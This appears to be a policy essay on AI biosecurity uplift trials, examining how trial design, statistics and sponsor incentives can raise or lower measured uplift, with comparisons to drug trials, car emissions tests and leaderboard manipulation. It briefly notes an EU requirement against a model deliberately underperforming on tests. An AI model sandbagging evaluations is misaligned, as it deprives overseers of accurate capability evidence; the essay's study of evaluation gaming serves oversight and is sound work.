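Refusals can lower measured uplift because a model that refuses a request cannot help with it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, warn that reporting only tests with safeguards on can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. Zhang and colleagues ran four models without human users on their longest exercise. Two refused most or all of the prompts, and the team scored each refusal as zero. If two of four models score zero, the average across all four is half the average of the other two.

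Human users seem to have had less trouble. In the same study, 89.6 per cent of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. But this figure comes from an automated reading of their written comments, so it includes anyone who had trouble and did not mention it. Participants could also switch to another model after a refusal. Neither team compared users with filters on and off, so neither measured how filters affect uplift.

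The choice of model version affects measured uplift because models improve quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks before the Active Site trial ended, so most of the work relied on older models. In the on-screen study, Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, and only 11 per cent of participants used it. A developer could lower the measured uplift by scheduling a trial just before an upgrade, and could reasonably defend the timing because every trial has to start at some point. Under the STREAM reporting standard, developers should state the exact version, the active safeguards and the elicitation methods. The standard is mainly for automated tests, but the same details would help readers judge an uplift trial.

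Tools may matter most where the model makes a specific kind of mistake. In the DNA assembly task, models often gave the Active Site participants wrong sequences and materials. The AI arm placed its first orders for materials sooner than the control arm, but ordered the correct ones at about the same rate. The planners had expected AI to add 27 points on this task, but it added none. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems built for biology that make fewer errors in sequence analysis. A trial that included one might produce quite different results, even with the same participants and the same general-purpose model.

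### Training and trust

The best evidence that users don't get all the help an AI system can give comes from comparing their scores with those of the AI working alone. On a test of molecular biology skills, Zhang and colleagues found that AI alone scored 49 per cent and novices with AI scored 25. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the scores were 61 and 42. Both gaps are larger than the 15-point threshold. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, novices with AI outscored the best model alone, by 28 per cent to 21.

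Training might close some of the gap. An employee of an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that somebody who had never used generative AI would show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning. The Active Site participants had four hours of training, and some then hardly used the models. The team counted 40 per cent who never uploaded an image, but the true share may be lower because it could not export files uploaded to Claude.

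Heavier use did not predict success, though, which seems to count against the training explanation. In the AI arm, exchanging one standard deviation more text with the models per session was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success at cell culture (confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). For uploaded images, the figure was 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52). People with more AI experience before the trial also did not gain detectably more from access, and their estimated gain was smaller.

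This is weak evidence against training. The team tested the relationship on cell culture only, and the interval for text use allows for anything from a modest harm to a large benefit. Participants also chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions. Most importantly, training is supposed to improve the quality of participants' questions, which word and image counts cannot measure. A trial could test the explanation directly by randomly assigning half the AI arm to a longer training course.

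The content of a training course matters as well as its length. In the on-screen study, novices who deferred more to the AI tended to do better, yet 83 per cent made some attempt to check its answers. Teaching people to distrust a model would probably lower their scores on questions that it answers better than they do. In the DNA assembly task, where models often gave wrong answers, the same warning might have helped. A sponsor could defend a course with or without the warning as responsible teaching.

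### Session length

Longer sessions raise measured uplift if the AI arm keeps improving and the control arm does not. Zhang and colleagues collected participants' best answers every 30 minutes. With AI, scores rose over time on most test sets, while the control arm's scores hardly changed, so shorter sessions would have produced less uplift.

In the laboratory, AI seems to have made people faster at cell culture. Half the AI arm had succeeded by day 31, and half the control arm by day 45. If AI only speeds people up, a longer trial shrinks the measured uplift by giving the slower group time to catch up. A much shorter trial may hide any difference because almost nobody in either group succeeds. Active Site gives the compressed timetable as one likely reason why so few people finished the core tasks. The right length is the time the target user would have, but estimates of that could easily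 differ by months.

### Who takes part, and for what pay

The Active Site participants were mostly undergraduates. Those who took a test of non-verbal reasoning at the end averaged about 115, against a general average of 100. One standard deviation of extra reasoning ability nearly doubled the odds of success at cell culture, but it did not detectably change how much AI helped. Recruiting more able people would therefore raise success in both arms. On a task that almost nobody can do, this may also increase the uplift in percentage points, because the difference between the arms can only be small when both success rates are near zero.

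Skill at using AI is a separate factor. Some of the novices in the on-screen study had already worked on evaluating language models or writing prompts for them, which may have raised the result above what ordinary beginners would achieve. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested measuring this experience during recruitment and balancing it between the arms instead of leaving it to chance.

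Motivation is harder to imitate, because a real attacker would want the result, whereas a stand-in may want only the wages. Active Site paid by the hour and added a bonus for completing the study. Zhang and colleagues paid $28 or $50 an hour and offered no performance bonus to most of the people answering written questions. Low motivation could lower the measured uplift if people with AI accept the first answer and stop, or raise it if people without AI give up. Neither team varied the pay, so it is unclear which effect is stronger.

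Paying participants for success would bring their motives closer to an attacker's, but Paskov and colleagues point out that it also gives the control group a reason to cheat by secretly using AI. Zhang's team argued that people on flat hourly pay had little to gain from doing so.

### Help that reaches the control arm

Active Site blocked AI tools on the participants' laptops and on the network. In exit surveys, four of the 76 people in the control arm admitted occasionally using AI for the study, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Others may have used AI without admitting it. Some practitioners recommend letting participants admit to cheating after the trial without penalty.

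Researchers can also help the control arm openly. For the longest on-screen exercise, the team gave both arms the scientific paper the task was based on. The control arm scored 58 per cent and the AI arm 53, making this the only one of the eight test sets without an advantage for AI. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper turned a search problem into a reading exercise. The exercise had other faults, including a missing instruction, which may also have affected the scores. Still, a sponsor that wanted to measure low uplift could give both arms excellent documents and truthfully say that it had treated them equally.

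Even a well-sized trial can lose most of its power through dilution, which happens when some of the AI arm gets no benefit or some of the control arm gets AI help. Suppose each arm has 75 people, and 40 per cent succeed with AI but only 15 per cent without it. Researchers use a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, which looks only for a benefit from AI. If half the AI arm never learns to use the model, those people succeed 15 per cent of the time, and the arm's overall rate falls to 27.5 per cent. If one in ten control participants also secretly gets the full benefit of AI, the control rate rises to 17.5 per cent. The normal approximation gives these results:

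| Situation | True uplift in the trial | Power | Chance of a halt under the 15-point rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dilution | 25 points | 97% | 92% |
| Half the AI arm gets no benefit | 12.5 points | 59% | 35% |
| The same, and one in ten controls gets full benefit | 10 points | 43% | 23% |

The model is equally capable in all three rows. Most of the drop in measured uplift comes from the AI arm, so a sponsor that strictly policed cheating but neglected to train participants would still cut it by half.

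### How hard the task is

The same help from AI can produce very different uplift on easy and hard tasks. Suppose that AI always doubles the odds of success:

| Control arm succeeds | AI arm succeeds | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 points |
| 25% | 40% | 15 points |
| 40% | 57% | 17 points |
| 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| 90% | 95% | 5 points |

This AI system, which doubles the odds of success on every task, would reach the 15-point threshold only on tasks that between 25 and 60 per cent of the control arm can do. In the Active Site trial, 55 per cent of the control arm succeeded at cell culture, which is inside that range, but far fewer than 25 per cent completed the full set of core tasks. The DNA assembly results show that real AI help does not always double the odds.

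A sponsor that wants a low result can choose a very hard task and defend it as realistic, since making a weapon is hard. It could run a small pilot to estimate how many people succeed without AI. It is also easy to misjudge the difficulty in good faith. Hong and colleagues consulted experts and ran pilot tests, but still expected nearly three times as many successes in the control arm as they got.

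Requiring people to finish several tasks makes success rarer still. If 40 per cent succeed at each of three unrelated tasks without AI and 57 per cent with it, about 6 per cent finish all three without AI and 19 per cent with it. The uplift falls from 17 percentage points for one task to about 12 for all three, but the ratio of success rates rises from 1.4 to 2.9. A developer that feared a halt would prefer to test the full sequence if the halt rule used percentage points, and a single task if it used ratios.

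### Which outcome counts, and for whom

Once a trial is over, its results can still look quite different depending on what the analysts count. All of these figures come from the Active Site trial:

| Outcome | People counted | AI arm | Control arm | Uplift | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | Everyone | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 points | 0.759 |
| RNA measurement, partial success | Everyone | 18.2% | 9.2% | 9.0 points | 0.084 |
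| Cell culture, partial success | Everyone | 75.3% | 64.5% | 10.9 points | 0.099 |
| Cell culture, full success | Everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 points | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, full success | Regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 17.2 points | 0.025 |

P is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05. When the analysts count only regular attenders, most of whom came to at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the cell culture result is significant and exceeds the 15-point threshold. Whether it would halt training depends on how the halting rule treats absentees.

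The change comes from leaving out 25 people, 13 in the AI arm and 12 in the control arm. Subtracting the results without them from the full results shows that only two of them in each arm succeeded. AI made no visible difference among these people, who rarely attended, so including them shrinks the measured difference between the arms.

Either count is defensible. Counting only regular attenders makes sense because a determined attacker would not drop out after a week. But AI access may affect who gives up, so the people who remain in the two arms may differ in ways that random assignment would have prevented. In the Active Site trial, exactly 64 regular attenders remained in each arm. The equal numbers are reassuring, but they do not prove that the two groups were alike. The team counted everyone in its main analysis.

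The choice of statistical test can also determine whether the 13.6-point result for cell culture is reported as significant. Hong and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which tends to give larger P values in small samples. They had first registered the simpler z-test but replaced it before learning who was in which arm. The z-test would have given P of about 0.04 for cell culture with everyone counted. A two-sided test, which also allows for AI making performance worse, would roughly double the P values for cell culture in the table.

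Testing more outcomes makes a false finding of uplift more likely. The Active Site team tested one main outcome and four secondary ones, and did not adjust the secondary tests for multiple comparisons because each task measured a different skill. That is defensible in a research paper, but it would create false alarms if any significant outcome could halt training. If AI has no effect and a trial tests five independent outcomes at the 5 per cent level, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent. When outcomes overlap, as they did at Active Site, the chance is lower, though usually still above 5 per cent.

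Testing each of the five outcomes at 1 per cent would bring the chance of a false alarm back to about 5 per cent. But stricter tests also miss more real effects. In the dilution example, where half the AI arm got no benefit, power would fall from 59 per cent to 32 per cent. Both a rival and a developer that feared a halt would want many outcomes, but the rival would want no correction and the developer would want a strict one.

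### How many people take part

A larger sample does not change the uplift that a trial finds on average, but it can greatly change the chance of a halt. Suppose 15 per cent succeed without AI and 25 per cent with it, so the true uplift is 10 points. One rule halts training if the estimate is at least 15 points. Another halts it if a one-sided test finds any significant uplift. The normal approximation gives these chances of a halt:

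| People in each arm | Estimate of at least 15 points | Any significant uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33% | 22% |
| 100 | 19% | 55% |
| 400 | 4% | 97% |

A developer that expects a true uplift of 10 points should want a large trial under the first rule, because a small one may overshoot the threshold by luck. Under the second rule, it should want a small trial, because a large one would almost certainly detect the uplift. Cost would give it a good excuse for keeping the trial small, since a trial with 400 people in each arm would cost roughly $10 million at the Active Site trial's cost of about $12,400 per participant.

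## Do sponsors in fact choose designs that favour them?

No uplift trial has yet been able to halt a training run, so nobody has seen how a sponsor behaves when one can. The evidence comes from medicine and car testing, where results have mattered commercially for decades, and from AI evaluations with less at stake. Sponsors in these fields often get results that suit them, but it is harder to tell how much of this comes from the design of the test and how much from choosing which results to report.

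### The same drugs under different funders

Drugs tend to do well in trials that their makers fund, but this may be because companies fund trials of drugs that work. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoids this problem by comparing trials of the same drugs that had different funders. For example, Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, was the only funder of 14 trials that compared it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

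Oostrom's main analysis covers 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. All were double-blind, meaning that neither the patients nor the people assessing them knew who had received which drug. For each pair of drugs, she measures how far one drug beat the other when its maker was involved, and subtracts how far it did so when its maker was not. Paroxetine, another antidepressant, shows the calculation:

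| Trials of paroxetine against a placebo | Patients who improved on paroxetine | Patients who improved on placebo | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker involved | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| Maker not involved | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

The sponsorship effect for this pair is the difference between the two advantages, 14 percentage points. Across all pairs, the effect is 0.17 standard deviations, about half the average drug's advantage of 0.35. On average, a drug has a 24 per cent chance of beating the others in its trial by a statistically significant margin, and its maker's involvement raises that chance by 10 percentage points.

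Companies often test a drug earlier in its life than other funders do, and a drug may win approval partly because its first results were lucky. Later trials would then look worse whoever paid for them. When Oostrom allows for time since approval, the effect falls from 0.17 to 0.14, so such luck can explain only a small part of it.

The effect is 83 per cent of the average advantage when both sets of trials have industry funding, and 39 per cent when Oostrom compares industry trials with trials that have no commercial sponsor. She attributes the gap to competing companies pushing in opposite directions, whereas a university or government agency has no reason to favour either drug. If a developer and a rival each sponsored an uplift trial of the same model, their results might differ just as widely.

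### Unpublished trials or slanted designs?

Oostrom attributes most of the sponsorship effect to publication. Trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug did well, whereas success made little difference for drugs whose makers had not sponsored the trial. When she added 77 unpublished trials to the analysis, the effect fell by 20 per cent.

Many more trials are probably missing. Oostrom's data contained results for only 23 per cent of the relevant antidepressant trials that companies and researchers registered between 2006 and 2010. If three trials were missing for every one in her data, and they resembled the known unpublished ones, the effect would shrink by about 90 per cent. She calls this a back-of-the-envelope exercise, and it depends on assumptions about trials that nobody outside the companies has seen.

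She found little sign that sponsors had designed their trials differently. Trials of the same pair were similar in size, length, dose and severity of patients' illness, whoever paid for them. Her best estimate is that these features explain 4 per cent of the sponsorship effect, but the confidence interval runs from minus 38 to plus 45 per cent, so they could still explain nearly half of it. She also had no data on some features that could matter, such as how closely staff monitored the patients.

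If unpublished trials cause most of the sponsorship effect, preregistration (filing the plan with a dated registry before seeing the data) should reduce it, because a registered trial leaves a public record even if its sponsor never publishes the result. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish unregistered trials. The effect fell from 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 to about 0.07 in later ones. It was close to zero in preregistered trials, though the difference between registered and unregistered trials was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Registration may not explain the whole decline, because norms about openness were changing at the same time and a 2007 American law required sponsors to report results.

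### Weak comparators and convenient doses

Oostrom compares trials of the same pair of drugs, so her main figure leaves out an important design choice, the choice of competitor. She examines this separately and finds that sponsors choose weaker competitors. They also fund more effective drugs, which partly supports the innocent explanation that companies back products that work. But that explanation cannot account for why the same drug beats the same competitor by more when its maker is involved.

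A sponsor can also make a good competing drug look worse by giving too low a dose, which reduces the benefit, or too high a dose, which causes side effects. Heres, Davis and colleagues looked for such choices in trials that compared newer antipsychotics with one another (*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, 2006). They first replaced the drug names in 30 abstracts with letters and removed the doses. Two doctors who did not know the sponsors then judged which drug each abstract favoured, and in 27 of the 30 they picked the sponsor's drug.

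The title describes a circle that cannot reflect the real merits of the three drugs. If olanzapine were simply the best, it should also win when a competitor pays. Reading the full reports, Heres and colleagues found several choices that might have helped the sponsor:

- Some competitors capped olanzapine at 15 milligrams a day, which excluded the most effective dose of 20.
- Some trials allowed up to 12 milligrams of risperidone, although studies from the mid-1990s had found no added benefit above 8 and more side effects. Its maker used 2 to 6 milligrams in some of its own trials.
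- New drugs faced older ones that had been on sale for years, and the reports rarely said whether the trial had excluded patients for whom the older drug had already failed.
- Some trials declared two drugs equally effective if the new one achieved little more than 60 per cent of the other's benefit.

Heres and colleagues say that their analysis is speculative and does not prove that any of these choices changed a result. Oostrom found no detectable difference in doses between sponsored and other trials, which gives some reason for doubt. But her checks used starting or minimum doses, so they could miss a low cap on the maximum dose.

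*A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* (2009), by a group that overlapped with Heres's, weakens the case further. It combined 78 blinded trials with 13,558 participants and used one symptom measure, chosen in advance, for every drug. The results no longer formed a circle, since olanzapine slightly beat risperidone and both beat quetiapine. Removing the company-sponsored trials did not change the results, and aripiprazole did worse than olanzapine in two trials that aripiprazole's maker funded.

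Much of the earlier pattern probably arose because sponsors had emphasised their drugs' best results in the abstracts. A company can measure a dozen outcomes honestly and highlight the two it likes. Sponsors could do the same with an uplift trial if the authority reads only the headline result, although a halt rule that names one outcome would make this harder.

The meta-analysis still found signs that dose matters. Clozapine did no better than risperidone overall, but it was clearly better in the two trials with average doses above 400 milligrams. This was also the only pair of drugs for which results differed significantly by sponsor, so the effects of dose and sponsorship are difficult to separate. The meta-analysis excluded trials in which patients and doctors knew who was receiving which drug, because the researchers had previously found that such trials favoured the sponsor. Uplift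 trials resemble those excluded trials in that participants always know whether they have AI.

Sponsors sometimes test a product they want to fail. A 1996 review concluded that St John's wort, a herbal remedy, worked better than a placebo for mild to moderate depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then ran a trial and concluded that the herb did not work for major depression. According to Oostrom, critics objected that Pfizer had tested it on seriously depressed patients, whom even the herb's strongest supporters did not expect it to help. Both findings could be correct, because they concern depression of different severity.

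### What ordinary quality checks miss

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh and colleagues, combines 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Industry studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Most of these papers did not compare studies of the same product with different funders, so better products and comparisons with weaker competitors may both contribute to the ratios.

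The reviewers also checked whether the industry studies were worse by the usual standards. They looked at random assignment, dropouts and unreported outcomes, and found no difference except that industry studies were more often properly blinded. These checks assess how well researchers carried out a study, so they can miss an unfair comparison. A trial can assign patients perfectly at random to a good drug or to an inadequate dose of its competitor. Similarly, an uplift trial could pass every check on its randomisation even if the sponsor had given participants in the AI arm too little training.

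Conclusions also agreed with results less often in industry studies than in other studies (ratio 0.83, confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98). A reader who looked only at the conclusions would therefore have formed too favourable a view, even where the results were sound.

### Carmakers that wanted low numbers and then high ones

Until 2020, European carmakers had to meet limits on carbon dioxide emissions measured by an old laboratory test, NEDC, so low results on that test helped them comply. The European Union was meanwhile introducing a more realistic test, WLTP, and planned to base later limits on its results. The consolidated European Union (2025) regulation on car emissions sets the 2025 target 15 per cent below the 2021 target, which depended on how cars performed in the new test in 2020. High results on the new test would therefore make the later targets easier to meet.

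The Commission's scientists found emissions figures that fit both incentives. For each type of car, the maker declares an emissions value and has the car measured in a supervised test. On the old test, declared values were typically about 4 per cent below the measured ones. In 114 sets of data from the new test, they averaged 4.5 per cent above the measured ones, according to *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels*, a report from the BVRLA, a British vehicle rental association. The scientists also found "some evidence" that makers set up cars to produce high measurements on the new test and low ones on the old.

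Transport & Environment, a campaign group, described some of the methods. Carmakers tested with depleted batteries, so that the engine burned extra fuel to recharge them, and adjusted when the car changed gear. In an example from the group's *Documents reveal*, a car that properly emits 100 grams per kilometre might measure 105 after such changes, and the maker could then declare a figure 4.5 per cent higher, or about 110. A target 15 per cent below that would be about 93. If the maker then tested honestly, it would have to reduce real emissions by about 7 per cent instead of 15.

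Autovista24's *EU Commission wary of inflated CO2 levels in WLTP testing* quotes a letter in which the Commission warned that carmakers could inflate their results on the new test without affecting those on the old one, which still determined compliance. The carmakers denied any trickery. A cautious company might well declare a value slightly above its measurement to leave a margin for later checks, but the same caution should have applied to the old test, where companies declared values below their measurements.

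The Commission changed the rules before the baseline year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2043* (2018) required carmakers to report the measured values for new cars registered in 2020 as well as the declared ones. It also required a correction for the battery's state of charge, specified how to calculate gear changes, and made carmakers use the same driving mode in both tests for automatic cars that offered a choice. These requirements match the methods that campaigners had described, although the regulation contains no accusation of cheating.

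Much of this may have been legal. Transport & Environment complained that makers could push results up or down "within the letter of the rules". Every test needs some tolerance, for example in how closely the driver follows the set speed. Another European Union regulation had to state that makers should not exploit this tolerance.

The same reversal could happen under a halt rule based on the change in uplift. Suppose a developer had to stop when uplift rose 10 points above that of its previous model. It would want a high result in the first trial and a low one in the second. It could train users well in the first trial and badly in the second, and each trial might look reasonable to someone who saw only that one.

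### Uplift trials run by AI developers

OpenAI published one of the first uplift trials on biological threats in January 2024, in *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation*. The trial included 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse requests. Participants answered written questions about five stages of planning, and OpenAI scored the answers on measures such as accuracy and completeness.

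| Measure, on a 10-point scale | Gain with GPT-4, experts | Gain with GPT-4, students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

OpenAI described these as mild uplifts and reported that they were not statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, a strict method of adjusting for multiple comparisons. In an essay the following month, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the company, pointed out that the gain in the experts' accuracy would have been significant without the correction. He argued that so strict a standard was wrong for a study of danger.

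Correcting for multiple comparisons is ordinary practice in medicine, where a false finding that a drug works can harm patients. When researchers are looking for a danger, missing it may be worse than raising a false alarm. With 25 people in each arm, a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level has about a 55 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Correcting for ten comparisons lowers that chance to about 21 per cent. OpenAI would have preferred a reassuring result, and it chose a method that made one more likely. But nothing suggests that it chose the correction for that purpose, and it also published the gains, which allowed Marcus to dispute its interpretation.

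Anthropic reported a much higher figure in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a document describing the model's tests and risks. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those with a version of Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as much. Each group had only eight to ten people. Anthropic released the model under stricter protections than it had used before because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them.

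Anthropic designed the trial, removed the safeguards and published a large uplift that brought it extra work. This counts against the idea that a developer will always arrange a low result. But the result did not stop the company from training or selling the model, and a reputation for both capability and caution has some commercial value.

Outsiders cannot fully judge how fair the trial was because the system card did not include the complete tasks or the scoring guide, which might help someone with bad intentions. Paskov and colleagues cite Anthropic as an example of a developer that leaves important methods out of its published results for safety reasons. This secrecy may be justified, but it would also hide a biased design.

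Of the 16 uplift studies that practitioners discussed with Paskov's team, nine had been published, four were under review, and three were unlikely ever to be published, for commercial or security reasons. This is a better publication record than Oostrom found among registered drug trials. But the team learned of these studies by asking the people who had run them, and only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company.

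### Choosing the best of many models

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A high rank is good publicity. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that a few large companies could test many private versions of their models there and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

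Even if all 27 versions are equally good, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations of the random error above their true level. If chance typically moves a score by 10 points, the winner would gain about 20 points from luck. In practice the versions differ, so part of the winner's lead is real, but the public may not get the winning version. Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4, tuned for conversation, that ranked second. The version people could download ranked far lower.

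*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) treats leaderboard manipulation as established enough to study its causes. The paper simulates AI developers, evaluators and customers, with developers publishing their best result so far, so their scores never fall. Keeping the test questions secret narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on most tests, but widened it on a few.

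Under a halt rule, a developer with the same freedom to choose among 27 versions might instead submit the one that helped beginners least, perhaps because it gave long answers or refused more often. It would still have tested a real model and reported the result accurately.

### Bias without a financial stake

Psychotherapy researchers seldom own the treatments they study, but they often believe in them. *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances* (Luborsky et al., 1999) examined 29 studies that compared one therapy with another. It measured the researchers' preferences from their earlier publications, their own ratings and their colleagues' opinions. The correlation between preference and result was 0.85, where 1 would mean the preference predicted the result perfectly.

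That figure is probably too high. *Researcher Allegiance in Psychotherapy Outcome Research* (Munder and colleagues, 2013) combined 30 meta-analyses and found a correlation of about 0.26 between researchers' preference for a therapy and its results. Preference would then account for roughly 7 per cent of the variation in results, compared with 72 per cent in the earlier study. Even the smaller correlation does not prove bias, since a researcher may prefer a therapy because it did well in earlier trials, just as a drug company may back a product because it is good.

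A researcher's preference for one treatment could plausibly affect a trial's result even if nobody intends to be unfair. For example, a researcher who has spent years developing a therapy may train its therapists personally, but leave the comparison treatment to people with a short manual. The designers' opinions could similarly affect how users are trained in an uplift trial.

### How far each case applies to a halt rule

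The car tests are the closest match. They were compulsory, they produced a number that set a legal limit, and the companies had a large part in preparing what was tested. A maker could not withhold a bad result as a drug company could, so the obvious things to adjust were the test conditions and declared values. A developer under a halt rule would be in a similar position but with more freedom, because the car tests specify battery charge and gear changes, while there is no agreed standard for how much training a novice should receive.

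Even small adjustments would make a halt less likely. If a developer cut the 18-point uplift in the earlier example by a tenth, about the size of the inflation in the campaigners' car example, the chance of a halt would fall from 69 per cent to about 58 per cent.

The drug trials suggest that much larger distortions are possible. Removing the sponsorship effect would roughly halve a sponsored drug's advantage, and halving the uplift in an AI trial would cut the chance of a halt to about 15 per cent. But most of the effect in medicine seems to come from unpublished trials, and a halt rule could require developers to report every trial. Sponsors would then have more reason to choose designs that favour them, and Oostrom's confidence interval is too wide to show how much they could gain that way.

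Drug companies also face a harder task than an AI developer that wants a low result. They need to show a benefit, which requires a working drug and a competent trial. A developer can get a null result from a weak design, which may look like ordinary carelessness. Sponsorship may also bias results more when the stakes are higher. Oostrom found larger sponsorship effects for drugs with more prescriptions, although impressive trial results may have led to more prescriptions. A halt in training could cost a leading developer far more than a disappointing antidepressant trial costs the drug's maker.

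The AI cases involve the right technology but are weak evidence of how developers would behave under a binding rule. Nobody forced OpenAI or Anthropic to stop training because of their uplift trials, and both published figures that critics could use against them. A company may be willing to publish such figures while it still decides how to respond to them. The leaderboard is better evidence of what developers do when one public number matters to them, though they wanted that number to be high and would want a low one in a trial that could halt training.

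Allegiance applies most directly to the universities and charities that might design the trials instead of the developer. The psychotherapy results are a reason to ask about their opinions on AI as well as their funding.

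## When should a finding of no uplift count?

A trial may find no uplift because the model helps participants little, which would be a good reason to let training continue. It may also find none because participants used the model badly, or because too few people took part to detect anything but a very large effect. An authority that accepts every null result therefore rewards developers for running poor trials. The authority needs rules on how participants use the model and on how large an uplift the trial must be able to rule out.

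### Whose use of the model counts

Whether a trial drew too little help from a model, known as under-elicitation, depends on who the help is for. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* compares scores on a virology test of 322 troubleshooting questions. Novices with AI scored 28 per cent, while the latest models working alone scored between 55 and 61. Part of the gap may come from differences between the models, but much of it probably comes from the users. The novices' score may be a fair measurement if the target user is a beginner who has hardly used a chatbot, but it is under-elicitation if the target user has learned to describe a problem fully and recognise a good answer.

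The answer also depends on the date, because people may get better at using AI with practice. Suppose 15 per cent of people complete a task without AI, 23 per cent of today's novices complete it with AI, and 35 per cent would do so after two years of regular practice. The uplift is 8 points for novices and 20 for practised users. Under the 15-point rule, training would stop only if the drafters meant practised users.

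The later user seems the better choice for a decision about training. People will use the finished model for years, and nobody can withdraw it if someone steals or publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). But a rival could claim that future users will reach almost any level of skill. Drafters could avoid this dispute by specifying an amount of practice that a trial can provide, such as 100 hours.

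Trial designers also have to choose participants' level of scientific skill. One argument for testing trained people is that past attackers were seldom beginners. People with graduate degrees led the biological programme of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, and American investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a senior army researcher. Trained people may also benefit from a new model sooner, so a trial of novices could detect the risk later. The argument for testing novices is that there are far more of them. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass death, a country of 300 million would have 300 such people. At the same rate, its 200,000 people with biology doctorates would include an average of only 0.2.

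A developer that feared a halt would prefer to test whichever group gained less from the model. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the biologists' accuracy rose more than the students', so a trial of students alone would have looked more reassuring. Those drafting the halt rule can prevent this by naming the target user in it before any developer has a model to test.

### What the EU Code and developers' own practice require

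The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes an elicitation standard. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, though they may also show compliance in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission's enforcement powers began.

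The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers of the most advanced models to use at least state-of-the-art methods to minimise under-elicitation and to stop a model from deliberately underperforming in a test. Their elicitation must at least match what the relevant misuse actors could achieve. It must also match the tools and software that people are expected to use with the model, including integrations the developer is only planning or considering. The standard therefore accounts for some future tools, but not for the skill a user might gain from two more years of practice.

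Under the Code, evaluators should also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to find software bugs or refusals that lowered the scores. The Code gives 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example of enough time for most evaluations, but the laboratory sessions alone lasted eight weeks in the Active Site trial.

These requirements suit tests of a model working alone better than trials with people. The Code's examples of elicitation are computing time, usage limits, tools, fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and prompts. The Code does not mention how long participants should practise or what would motivate them, although either could change the result of an uplift trial. It also sets no maximum for elicitation. That makes sense when the purpose is to find danger early, because too much elicitation then leads only to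 extra caution. Under a halt rule, however, a rival could use the missing maximum to justify help that no real attacker would have.

Developers' published practice has the same emphasis. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight companies report with the Code's elicitation clause. The practices it lists include setting flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in cyber tests and counting a task in weapons-related tests as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Both measures draw more out of the model without involving a human user. However, OpenAI and Anthropic removed refusals for some or all participants in their own uplift trials.

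McCaslin and colleagues point out that developers' reports often omit the details readers need to tell a weak model from poor elicitation. In their reporting standard, they also ask developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. A developer that answered honestly before a trial would have to admit if no possible result could rule the capability out.

### A minimum and a maximum for elicitation

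An authority could turn the Code's general duty into limits for a particular trial. The limits below on the model and its tools follow the Code fairly closely. Those on training, hours and pay are inferences from how trials can go wrong.

| Item | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The most capable version available when the trial starts | No fine-tuning that needs data or computing power the target user lacks |
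| Refusals | Removed | No extra training on the trial's own tasks |
| Tools | Everything the target user could install or buy, including image upload and specialist software | No tools that need a team of engineers to build |
| User training | Practice until participants pass a set test of AI use | No teaching of the laboratory task, and no coach who knows the answers |
| Hours | The time the target user would have | The same |
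| Pay | A bonus for success large enough to keep people trying | The same offer to both arms, and no bonus for using AI |

Removing refusals is the entry most open to dispute, since a real novice would encounter refusals. But an authority deciding whether to stop a training run needs to know what the model can do without safeguards, because safeguards may later fail. The Code has developers separately test how well safeguards work, and that evidence matters more for a decision about release.

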